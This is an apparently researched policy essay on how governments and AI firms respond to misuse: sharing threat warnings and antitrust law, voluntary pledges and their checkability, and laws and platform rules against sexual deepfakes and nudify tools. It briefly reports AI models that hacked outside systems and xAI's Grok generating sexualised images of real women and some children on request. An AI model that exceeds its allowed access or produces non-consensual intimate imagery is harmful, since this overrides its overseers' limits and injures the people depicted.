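For AI developers, the danger of sharing depends on what they share. A jailbreak is a piece of text, and no customer suffers if a developer blocks one that turns out to be harmless. But the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also covers "potential threat actors", which could mean particular people. A security researcher who tests jailbreaks for a living looks a lot like an attacker, and might lose access to several leading models in one week because of a mistaken warning. The forum's published descriptions of the agreement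 don't mention a way to appeal.

### The antitrust worry

Competition law rightly treats agreements between rivals with suspicion, because a meeting about safety can turn into a meeting about prices. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division said the division wanted to make sure AI companies weren't breaking the law by sharing information. The companies could no longer consult the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the department and the FTC had withdrawn in late 2024.

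The clearest example of this effect involves distillation by rival developers. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, later told Congress that members had been cautious about discussing even how to identify it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his testimony that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

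But distillation is an awkward test case because stopping it also protects the developers' profits. If three companies agree to shut out the same customer, the customer could reasonably call it a boycott. Sharing a warning about a fraudster's phone number is much less problematic. Four companies set up the terrorism database in 2016 without a special exemption, which suggests that law is not the only obstacle. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also discourage companies from sharing.

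The US government has reassured companies about antitrust risk before. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Some companies still hesitated, partly because the statement could not protect them from private lawsuits. Twenty months later, in December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which made explicit that such sharing does not violate antitrust law.

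That act covers ordinary cybersecurity but not most misuse of AI, and it may not last. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and its current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the act until 2035.

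Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance. In July 2026, the department said it would restart its programme of review letters for this purpose (Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026)). Just Security objects that such reviews often take months. A review might suit a permanent arrangement like the forum's, which needs an answer only once, but it is too slow for an urgent warning.

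On 23 July 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to extend the 2015 approach to AI. The Just Security article, whose writers had helped to develop the idea, supports the bill. An earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), shows how the exemption could work. A company relying on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The exemption would not cover sharing information to fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Companies could also coordinate a delay in releasing a model if they notified the government first, which goes well beyond sharing warnings and would give them more room for abuse.

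The listed risks include weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft of models by hostile states. A state-run influence campaign might qualify if it posed a significant threat to national security. The list does not include voice fraud against somebody's parents or sexual deepfakes of private individuals. The firms best placed to warn one another about those abuses would still rely on their lawyers' reading of ordinary law.

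## Industry codes and voluntary pledges

Besides exchanging warnings, rival firms can jointly promise to forbid the same conduct. If all ten voice-software firms had agreed on 1 June to ban imitating people without consent, there would have been no 183-day gap between the first firm's rule and the sixth's. A joint promise to "take steps against" voice fraud would have saved far less time, because each firm would still have needed to decide what to ban. Most real pledges are closer to the vague promise, although a few have become more precise.

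### The case for soft law

Gary Marchant makes the case for soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He argues that companies and governments can adopt it without waiting for a legislature, abandon the parts that don't work, and apply it in many countries at once. Marchant recalls people insisting, some 15 years earlier, that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. This shows how long people can wait for a statute, but it doesn't show that voluntary guidelines worked in the meantime.

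In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer argued that soft law had already become the main way the United States governs new technologies, because Congress acts too slowly to keep up with them. Thierer is a policy analyst who favours light regulation.

Advocates of voluntary codes rely on outside pressure as well as companies' good intentions. Marchant's best example is stem cell research, where leading journals publish work only from scientists who follow agreed standards, even though the standards aren't law. Insurers can refuse to cover firms that ignore a guideline, and courts can treat a well-established guideline as the standard of reasonable care. Companies may also follow codes to keep governments from passing stricter laws.

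Few programmes have such backing. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to make sure anyone kept the promises. Marchant concedes that AI is a difficult case, because some guidelines would require companies to give up profitable conduct, such as manipulating their users. Stem cell scientists have a reason to follow the rules because doing so gets their work published, but a voice-software firm that turns away suspicious customers mostly loses sales.

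### The case against

Critics say that companies write pledges in vague terms, choose whether to sign, and face no penalty for breaking them. After leading technology companies signed an accord on elections in 2024, the campaign group Free Press complained in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* that "lofty principles" were nice but implementation was what counted. The firms that sign may also be the ones that need a pledge least, since a company that makes its money from cloning voices without consent has no reason to sign a pledge against it.

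The most serious complaint is that a pledge can take the place of a law, because politicians can point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. This is hard to test, since nobody knows what a legislature would have done otherwise. But pledges already cover much of what a law might cover. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and describes the voluntary commitments of leading developers as the weakest design. Rost included them because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

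Advocates could accept nearly all of this and still prefer a weak pledge now to a strong law in five years. Whether they are right depends on how quickly companies sign pledges and whether signing changes what those companies do.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards, and guarding against theft of their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

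Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the pledges' vague wording.

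The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The pledge closest to misuse is the one on sharing information, which the researchers divided into four indicators.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
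| --- | --- |
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 |

That makes 34 points out of a possible 64, or 53%, the same as the overall average. But all 16 companies earned the first point for belonging to a government-run consortium, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm that its members share warnings about risks there. Without that point, the score drops to 38%.

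Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped sell the product. All 16 reported what their models can do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology's nature, capabilities and limitations. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made sound and pictures, but several companies got full marks because they don't make models that generate them. The eight that do averaged 84%, still the best result for any of the eight commitments.

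The researchers counted only public evidence, so these scores don't mean that companies kept about half of their promises. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights very well could score zero on that commitment because it sensibly keeps the details from thieves. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour, since nobody scored them before they signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest, but those six may have been more careful to begin with.

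The original July 2023 text also covered less than the publicity suggested. It applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so it did not cover the voice-cloning tools that fraudsters could already use. In September the White House extended it to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

The pledges outlasted some binding policy. President Biden's executive order on AI came three months after the first signatures, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the pledges. Advocates of soft law could cite this in its favor, although a company has little reason to withdraw a promise that no one is checking.

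### The AI elections accord of 2024

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders, 20 companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) names Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X among them. The number of signatories later rose to 27. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) mentions two earlier cases: the Biden robocalls and a recording that purportedly caught a leading Slovak candidate boasting of rigging the September 2023 election.

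The accord came 26 days after the Biden calls, which is quick for an agreement between 20 companies, but about four and a half months after the Slovak recording. The FCC had ruled on AI voices eight days before the accord by interpreting an old law. ElevenLabs, a voice-software company that later signed the accord, had suspended the account behind the fake voice within five days of the calls, according to a Bloomberg report at the time.

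The main advantage of the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) was that 20 companies accepted the same text on the same day, which would have taken months if each had copied the others. However, the text contains few rules. The signatories commit to "seeking to detect" deceptive content and to "working toward attaching machine-readable information" to what their models produce, so a company that tried and failed would have kept both promises. The accord lists publishing a policy on such content only as something that a company's response "may include".

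The accord would also have done little about the Biden calls, because its commitments on detecting and dealing with fakes apply to the signatories' online platforms and Steve Kramer used the telephone network. It excludes models meant mainly for business customers. Its definition of deceptive content covers sound, video and pictures but not text, so an operator with a hundred chatbot-written accounts could argue that the accord did not cover them.

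CyberScoop reported that, three months after the signing, policymakers and researchers were already warning that they had not seen enough concrete action. The fullest review is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school. It draws on what companies reported in answers to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, in updates to the accord's website, or in replies to the center's questions.

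About 85% of the signatories gave the senator some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the center. Across the three sets of reports, companies wrote about an average of 66.4% of the commitments. That figure does not measure whether they acted on them, and the center accepted the companies' statements without verifying them.

The companies' answers varied widely. Google reported election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, which outsiders could at least investigate. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation. Both answers count as progress reports under the accord because the companies never agreed on how to measure progress. Just Security also criticised the lack of concrete benchmarks.

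The Brennan Center noted that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. This is little evidence that the accord worked, because nobody can say what would have happened without it. The signatories' commitments ran only "through 2024", so they had expired by the time Germany held an election in February 2025. Before that vote, researchers found a Russian-linked network of websites carrying AI-made disinformation about it.

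### The EU's code on disinformation

The European Union began with a similarly loose pledge but kept revising it. In April 2018 the European Commission asked the industry to write a code of practice on disinformation, and five months later Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations had written one. The Commission had invited a panel of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics to comment. The panel said that the code had no measurable objectives and no enforcement tool, and that it did not amount to self-regulation.

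The European Commission reviewed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in September 2020 and found that signatories used different definitions, applied the code unevenly across countries and gave too little data to judge the results. In May 2021 it published guidance on strengthening the code, and on 16 June 2022, 34 signatories agreed a new version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms now had to report every six months on a public website, with figures for individual countries.

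This history weakens the claim that soft law is easy to revise. More than three and a half years passed between the two versions of the code, while the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, went from proposal to adoption in 22 months. It would be fairer to count only the 13 months between the Commission's guidance and the new code, but that is still a long time for a document that no parliament had to pass.

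More detailed reporting did let outsiders see what was missing. In *But Did They Really?* (2024), Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park found that many answers in the platforms' first reports under the new code were incomplete. In June 2025 the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024. It judged their efforts limited and could not verify many of their claims. These criticisms resemble the Brennan Center's but are more specific, because reviewers could compare each answer with the measure the company had accepted.

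Companies could still leave the code, and Twitter withdrew from the whole code in May 2023. Four months later, a TrustLab pilot study covering Poland, Slovakia and Spain reported that disinformation was easier to find on X (formerly Twitter) than on five other platforms. The withdrawal may not have contributed to this, since the company had also changed owners and dismissed most of its staff.

On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code as a *code of conduct* under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Signing remains voluntary, but the law requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create, and regulators can use the code to judge whether they have done enough. Regulators may also count it against a platform if it refuses to take part without a good explanation. The yearly independent audits required by the law must also cover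 a platform's commitments under the code.

Before the change took effect, the companies cut back their commitments. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, although the 2022 code had a section on fact-checking. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, compared the old and new lists of commitments and found that the large platforms had dropped 31% of the measures. Some of those measures may not have suited the service. But the timing suggests that companies will sign up to more when nobody audits them, so a longer list of commitments isn't necessarily better.

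A company that leaves the code is still bound by the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its advertising archive was inadequate and it obstructed researchers who wanted data. The code that X had abandoned when it was still called Twitter included commitments on both subjects.

### The EU's code on marking AI content

The EU passed the AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI output and disclose deepfakes, before drafting a voluntary code on how to meet those duties. The Commission started work on the code in November 2025, published a first draft on 17 December and planned to finish by June 2026, shortly before the duties took effect in August.

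The first draft was much more specific than the elections accord. A developer that signed would mark content in several ways, such as by attaching information to the file and adding a *watermark*, a pattern that software can find but people don't notice. The developer would also offer a free tool for checking whether its own system had made a file. An outsider could test the promise in an afternoon by generating a hundred pictures, compressing and cropping them, and counting how many the tool recognised.

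A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the law and find its own way to show that it does. Following an agreed method is easier than defending an invented one, so careful companies have a reason to sign that the 2018 disinformation code didn't give them. The code won't attract fraudsters, who have already decided to ignore the duty to disclose.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls on its most advanced models, a team to check that the controls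 work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three.

The companies wrote this text quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the idea came from a conversation Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the White House pledges of 2023.

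The accord had no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of the steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted it was wise to put so much faith in self-policing after several companies' models had hacked outside systems. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

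The signatories left open the possibility that the four steps would become law over time. But the vice president said the same day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, and Trump promised never to stifle the technology. This weakens one of the incentives Marchant relies on, because companies have less reason to keep their promises as a way of avoiding regulation if the president has just ruled it out.

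Sixty-five days later, on 3 December, the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed the deadlines below, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says who is on it |
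| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company says so |

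This is a clear improvement on 2023. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have missed its deadline. Journalists had no equally simple way to check whether a company was "empowering trust and safety teams", as the 2023 text put it.

The audit is much less certain. The deadlines include no date for finishing it and don't mention publishing the findings. The auditors report to the board committee of the company that hired them. They must be in place a month before the company has to have its minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. Those standards are internal, so a company with undemanding ones could pass easily. The controls are also narrowly worded. They are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem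 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord mostly covers what models might do by themselves or help someone do with weapons and computer networks, so a company could meet every deadline and still let a customer clone a stranger's voice.

### What makes a pledge checkable

An outsider can check a pledge if it names a precise act, a date, the party responsible and the evidence that party will publish. The pledges differ a good deal on these points.

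| Pledge | Precise act | Date | Who is responsible | Published evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, 2023 | Rarely | None | Every signatory, whatever its business | Required for one commitment of eight |
| AI elections accord, 2024 | Rarely | End of 2024 | Every signatory whose products are covered | Promised, in no set form |
| EU disinformation code, 2022 | Often | Reports every six months from large platforms | Each signatory, for the measures it accepts | Public reports, with audits since July 2025 |
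| White House, 2026 | For hiring and meetings | 31 December and 31 January | Each of six companies | A timetable, but no audit results |

The column on responsibility addresses a problem that Wang and colleagues found in the White House pledge, which asked companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights. Some of the zeros may therefore reflect how the pledge was written more than what the company did. They recommend addressing each commitment to a particular company or type of company, and having signatories report after six months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The Brennan Center would add independent audits, which signatories would pay for through a common fund so that no auditor depends on a single company. Under the 2026 accord, each company hires its own auditor.

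Making pledges checkable can lead companies to promise less, as the EU found when the platforms dropped almost a third of their measures. It can also push companies towards promises that are easy to verify but achieve little. For example, it is much easier to confirm that a company has hired an auditor than that its models are safer as a result.

For a specific abuse tactic this is less of a problem, because the action that would help is often easy to describe. The ten voice-software firms could promise that from 1 June none of them will clone a voice until the speaker has read out a randomly chosen sentence to show consent, and that each will publish the number of accounts it closes for evading the check. A researcher could test the first promise on 2 June by uploading a recording of a colleague and seeing which firms accept it.

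## From platform bans to law: sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. People have tried nearly every kind of rule against this abuse, and the dates are unusually well documented.

| Date | Event | Time since the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 December 2017 | Motherboard reports face-swapped pornography on Reddit | |
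| 26 January 2018 | Discord closes a group that shares it | 46 days |
| 7 February 2018 | Reddit bans it | 58 days |
| 1 July 2019 | Virginia's law takes effect | Nearly 19 months |
| 19 May 2025 | President Trump signs the Take It Down Act | 7 years 5 months |
| 19 May 2026 | The Act's 48-hour removal duty begins | 8 years 5 months |
| 1 August 2026 | Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools takes effect | 8 years 7 months |

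### Reddit's ban

Samantha Cole, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, found a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who was pasting film stars' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Cole (2017) explained in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* that the user had trained a face-swapping program with free software and pictures from image searches and YouTube. An ordinary graphics card could do the processing in hours. According to VICE, Motherboard's parent company, the user had started posting in late 2017, so Cole probably identified the abuse within weeks.

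The chat service Discord acted first. It shut down a group that was spreading the videos after Business Insider asked about it, and cited its existing policy against revenge porn (Sophos News, 2018). Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had also announced bans by the time Reddit acted on 7 February.

Reddit, too, already had a norm it could apply. Since 2015, a single rule had banned both sexual images posted without consent and sexual content involving minors. VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) describes how the company split that rule in two and then closed the main deepfake forum. Reddit also closed older communities such as r/CelebFakes, whose members had shared Photoshopped celebrity nudes for years. The women in those pictures had waited much longer than 58 days for Reddit to act, and it did so only after deepfakes had made the abuse newsworthy.

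Fifty-eight days is quick for a rule, but in that time the forum grew to nearly 90,000 subscribers, and by mid-January its members had built FakeApp, a program that let people without programming skills swap faces. Closing the forum could not remove FakeApp from people's computers. An earlier ban might have delayed the program a little, but somebody would probably have built a similar one anyway, since the method relied on free software.

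### Dedicated sites and nudify apps

Many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepFakes, a website founded in 2018 that combined a video library with a forum for people who made the videos. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, traces the move to Reddit's ban. By late 2023 the site had about 43,000 videos, with a combined 1.5 billion views. Reddit had removed the abuse from its own service, but it had no control over a site that existed to host the same material.

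Nudify apps then made even the forum unnecessary. A user uploads an ordinary photo of a clothed person and gets back a fake nude, so the targets are often classmates, colleagues and relatives. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) includes figures that RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, gave Minnesota legislators. More than 24 million people used such tools in a single month, and 16 of the websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. These figures measure interest in the tools and can't be used to calculate the number of victims, but they show that the audience was far bigger than that of Reddit's old forum.

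San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024, and about ten of the sites were offline or blocked in California within a year. In July 2025 the news site Indicator still found 85 nudify sites to study. Together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, and Indicator estimated that they might be making up to $36 million a year.

### Pressure through hosting and payment companies

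Nudify sites depend on companies that could refuse to serve them. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services to 62 of the 85 sites Indicator examined, and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 nudify apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that both companies removed dozens of such apps after press coverage. It also quotes a letter complaining to search engines that a search for "undress apps" returned direct links and lists of the best ones, with no warning.

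Payment companies can force change faster than legislatures can. On 4 December 2020, a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there six days later, and on 14 December Pornhub took down every video from an unverified uploader, which was most of its library.

In September 2024 the White House announced pledges by companies to combat image-based sexual abuse. Cash App and Square, two payment services, promised to curb payments to businesses that produce or promote the images. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models for this misuse and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate", which leaves that decision to each company. Common Crawl, which collects web pages that developers use for training, joined the five only in promising to source data responsibly. Visa,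 Mastercard and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were not on the list. xAI's chatbot caused the largest known episode of this abuse 15 months later.

In May 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-making models, banned models designed to imitate real people, citing payment companies' demands and new laws. The ban did not take the models out of circulation. Users had already downloaded many of them, and within weeks some users had uploaded thousands to another site.

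MrDeepFakes closed the same month. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes a notice in which the site's operators blamed data loss and the permanent loss of "a critical service provider", and said the site would not return. They did not name the provider or explain why the service ended. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, and journalists were about to identify a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind the site, so the operators may have had other reasons to stop.

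The closure did not reduce the abuse on other sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three forums that had separate sections for deepfakes and for other kinds of pornography. After the bill's passage and the closure, people shared and requested more deepfakes there than the trend in the other sections would have predicted. The study covered only three forums and could not separate the effects of the two events because they came so close together. Some of the closed site's users may also have stopped seeking deepfakes, which a study of other forums would not show.

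Critics of payment pressure point out that card companies are not accountable to voters and publish few reasons for their decisions. Lawful performers on Pornhub also lost their income because of the 2020 decision. These are serious objections to letting card companies decide which legal pornography people may buy. They are much weaker for a site that advertises fake nudes of anyone whose photo the customer has, because such a site has hardly any lawful business to lose.

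### Laws against sharing and making the images

Virginia extended its revenge porn law to faked images from July 2019. California followed with a right to sue, which took effect in January 2020, and most other states now have some law covering such images. These laws penalise the person who makes or shares a picture, who is often hard to find. RAINN told Minnesota's legislators that more than half of victims don't know who was responsible.

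Many of the laws also apply only if someone shared the picture. Three women told a Minnesota House committee in February 2026 that a man they had trusted for years had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One image started as a family photo on a private Facebook page. CNBC had reported in 2025 that there was no evidence he had distributed the images, so he did not appear to have broken any law. One woman, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were.

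The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women has the same limit. It requires member states to criminalise creating such images and then making them accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to comply.

The UK has gone further, although slowly. Sharing a sexual deepfake has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. In June 2025 Parliament also made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to, but ministers didn't bring that offence into force until 6 February 2026, 232 days later. The government set that date only after the scandal over xAI's chatbot in January 2026.

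### How the US removal duty works

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. That ban took effect as soon as President Trump signed the Act. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images on request, but Congress gave companies a year to prepare.

Someone who finds such a picture sends the platform a request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what it must contain: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a statement made in good faith that the person didn't consent to its publication, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and any identical copies it knows of. The victim doesn't have to prove who made the picture or show that it is a fake. They do have to find it first, and a new version of the same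 fake may need a new request. (StopNCII's fingerprints can catch copies on participating sites without one.)

The FTC enforces this duty. In the week before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. On 20 May 2026, one day after the duty began, the agency warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The FTC said they could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

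Those letters pose a limited challenge to nudify tools. The FTC (2026) said it had reason to believe that each site was a "covered platform" and gave victims no way to request removal. It gave the companies 48 hours to get in touch about their plans to comply, and noted that it had not formally decided whether they had broken the law. A nudify site could meet this demand by adding a request form and keep making the pictures. If it delivers them privately to customers, victims may never find anything to report.

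In 2018 the agency had sued a revenge porn site under its general law against unfair practices, according to a footnote in the letters. As with the FTC's rule on impersonation, the conduct was arguably already unlawful, and the new law mainly added a deadline and a penalty.

In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people whose requests a platform has ignored to a complaints website. Neither the letters nor this advice shows how often platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. The FTC could answer that by publishing how many complaints it receives about each company and what it does with them.

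### False reports and lawful pictures

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, opposed the removal duty before Congress passed it, expecting people to use it against pictures they merely disliked. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but not one that leaves an unlawful picture up. Even a 1% chance of a $53,088 penalty is an expected cost of about $530, far more than a website earns from almost any single post, so a cautious company will delete a reported picture before checking whether it is lawful. Unlike the removal procedure in US copyright law, the Act doesn't require an appeal for the person whose picture is removed, and it has no specific penalty for a false request.

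President Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. If a site has moderators review takedown requests, they can refuse one for a picture of a clothed politician. Lawful pornography is more vulnerable to wrongful removal, because even a careful moderator can't tell from a video whether a performer consented to its publication.

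Advocates for victims answer that delay causes most of the harm. In October 2023 a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, then a 14-year-old in Texas, and it took about nine months and a senator's intervention to get them off Snapchat. Platforms already banned such images then, but victims had no removal deadline to cite. Researchers who tested X also found that it responded better to copyright complaints than to reports of nonconsensual nudity.

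The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works with victims and had campaigned for a federal criminal law for more than a decade, welcomed the criminal part of the Act but did not support the removal duty, which it called highly susceptible to misuse. It feared that the administration would enforce the duty against platforms it disliked and spare its friends, and that large numbers of false requests would slow companies' responses to real ones.

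The 48-hour deadline for removal seems justified because these images can do severe harm within hours. Congress could still better protect lawful images by allowing appeals after removal and penalizing knowingly false requests. Neither change would make real victims wait longer.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

The Take It Down Act deals with pictures after someone has published them. In late December 2025, X let users create and publish them in the same place. Users could already address Grok, xAI's chatbot, in public replies, and a new feature let them edit any photo on the site with a click. Many asked Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, often in replies to the women's own posts, where the women and their followers would see the results. Some of the pictures showed children.

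The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 65% of all the images it produced. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated 1.8 million out of 4.4 million images over nine days, or 41%. The centre also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, but it based that figure on roughly 100 pictures in a sample of 20,000, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. By either estimate of the total, Grok produced more sexualised images in a fortnight than MrDeepFakes had collected videos in its first five years, although many of Grok's images were less explicit.

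xAI didn't lack a rule. Its terms already prohibited sexual depictions of real people without their consent. But the company had built a tool that broke the rule on request, and Grok also had a "spicy" mode for explicit content.

X and xAI changed Grok in two steps. On 9 January 2026, X limited image requests in replies to paying subscribers, a change the British government called insulting to victims. On 14 January, 16 days after the start of the centre's count, X said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users. It also said it would block such edits in places where they were illegal (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*). In early February, Reuters reporters could still get sexualised pictures of colleagues from Grok.

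Regulators moved at about the same speed. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Ofcom said it could not investigate pictures made in the separate Grok app, because the UK's Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot.

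Nobody outside the company can say which of these pressures worked. But the wider restriction came two days after Ofcom's announcement and four days after the first national block. Earlier criticism from users had led only to a restriction that exempted paying customers. It also helped that one owner controlled both the tool and the site. X could change Grok for all its users in a day, whereas no one had been able to withdraw FakeApp.

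The pictures also exposed a limit in the US removal duty, which was due to begin four months later. The Take It Down Act covers images of sexual acts and of uncovered body parts such as genitals or a woman's nipples. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, so the Act would not have required X to remove them. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* reports that slightly altered images, which are much harder to spot, have also been spreading on X.

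### Banning the tools

After the Grok incident, more lawmakers targeted the companies that supply the tools. The UK government had said in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, and in January it promised to do so in a bill already before Parliament. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, giving companies until 2 December to comply. Texas had legislated in 2025, and Minnesota followed with the broadest such law in the United States.

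| Rule | Who is responsible | When they break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | The platform that hosts the picture | It leaves the picture up for more than 48 hours after a valid request |
| Texas, 2025 | The owner of the website or app | They knew the person had not consented, or failed to remove the picture promptly when told |
| EU ban agreed in 2026 | The company that supplies the AI system | The system is meant for this purpose or lacks reasonable safeguards |
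| Minnesota, 2026 | Whoever controls the website, app or software | A user manages to make a prohibited picture |

Minnesota's legislators passed their law with one vote against, and the governor signed it on 7 May. It bars companies from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, which means adding a realistic intimate part that the original did not show. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue them. Under this law, the women who testified in February would not need to show that anybody had published their pictures.

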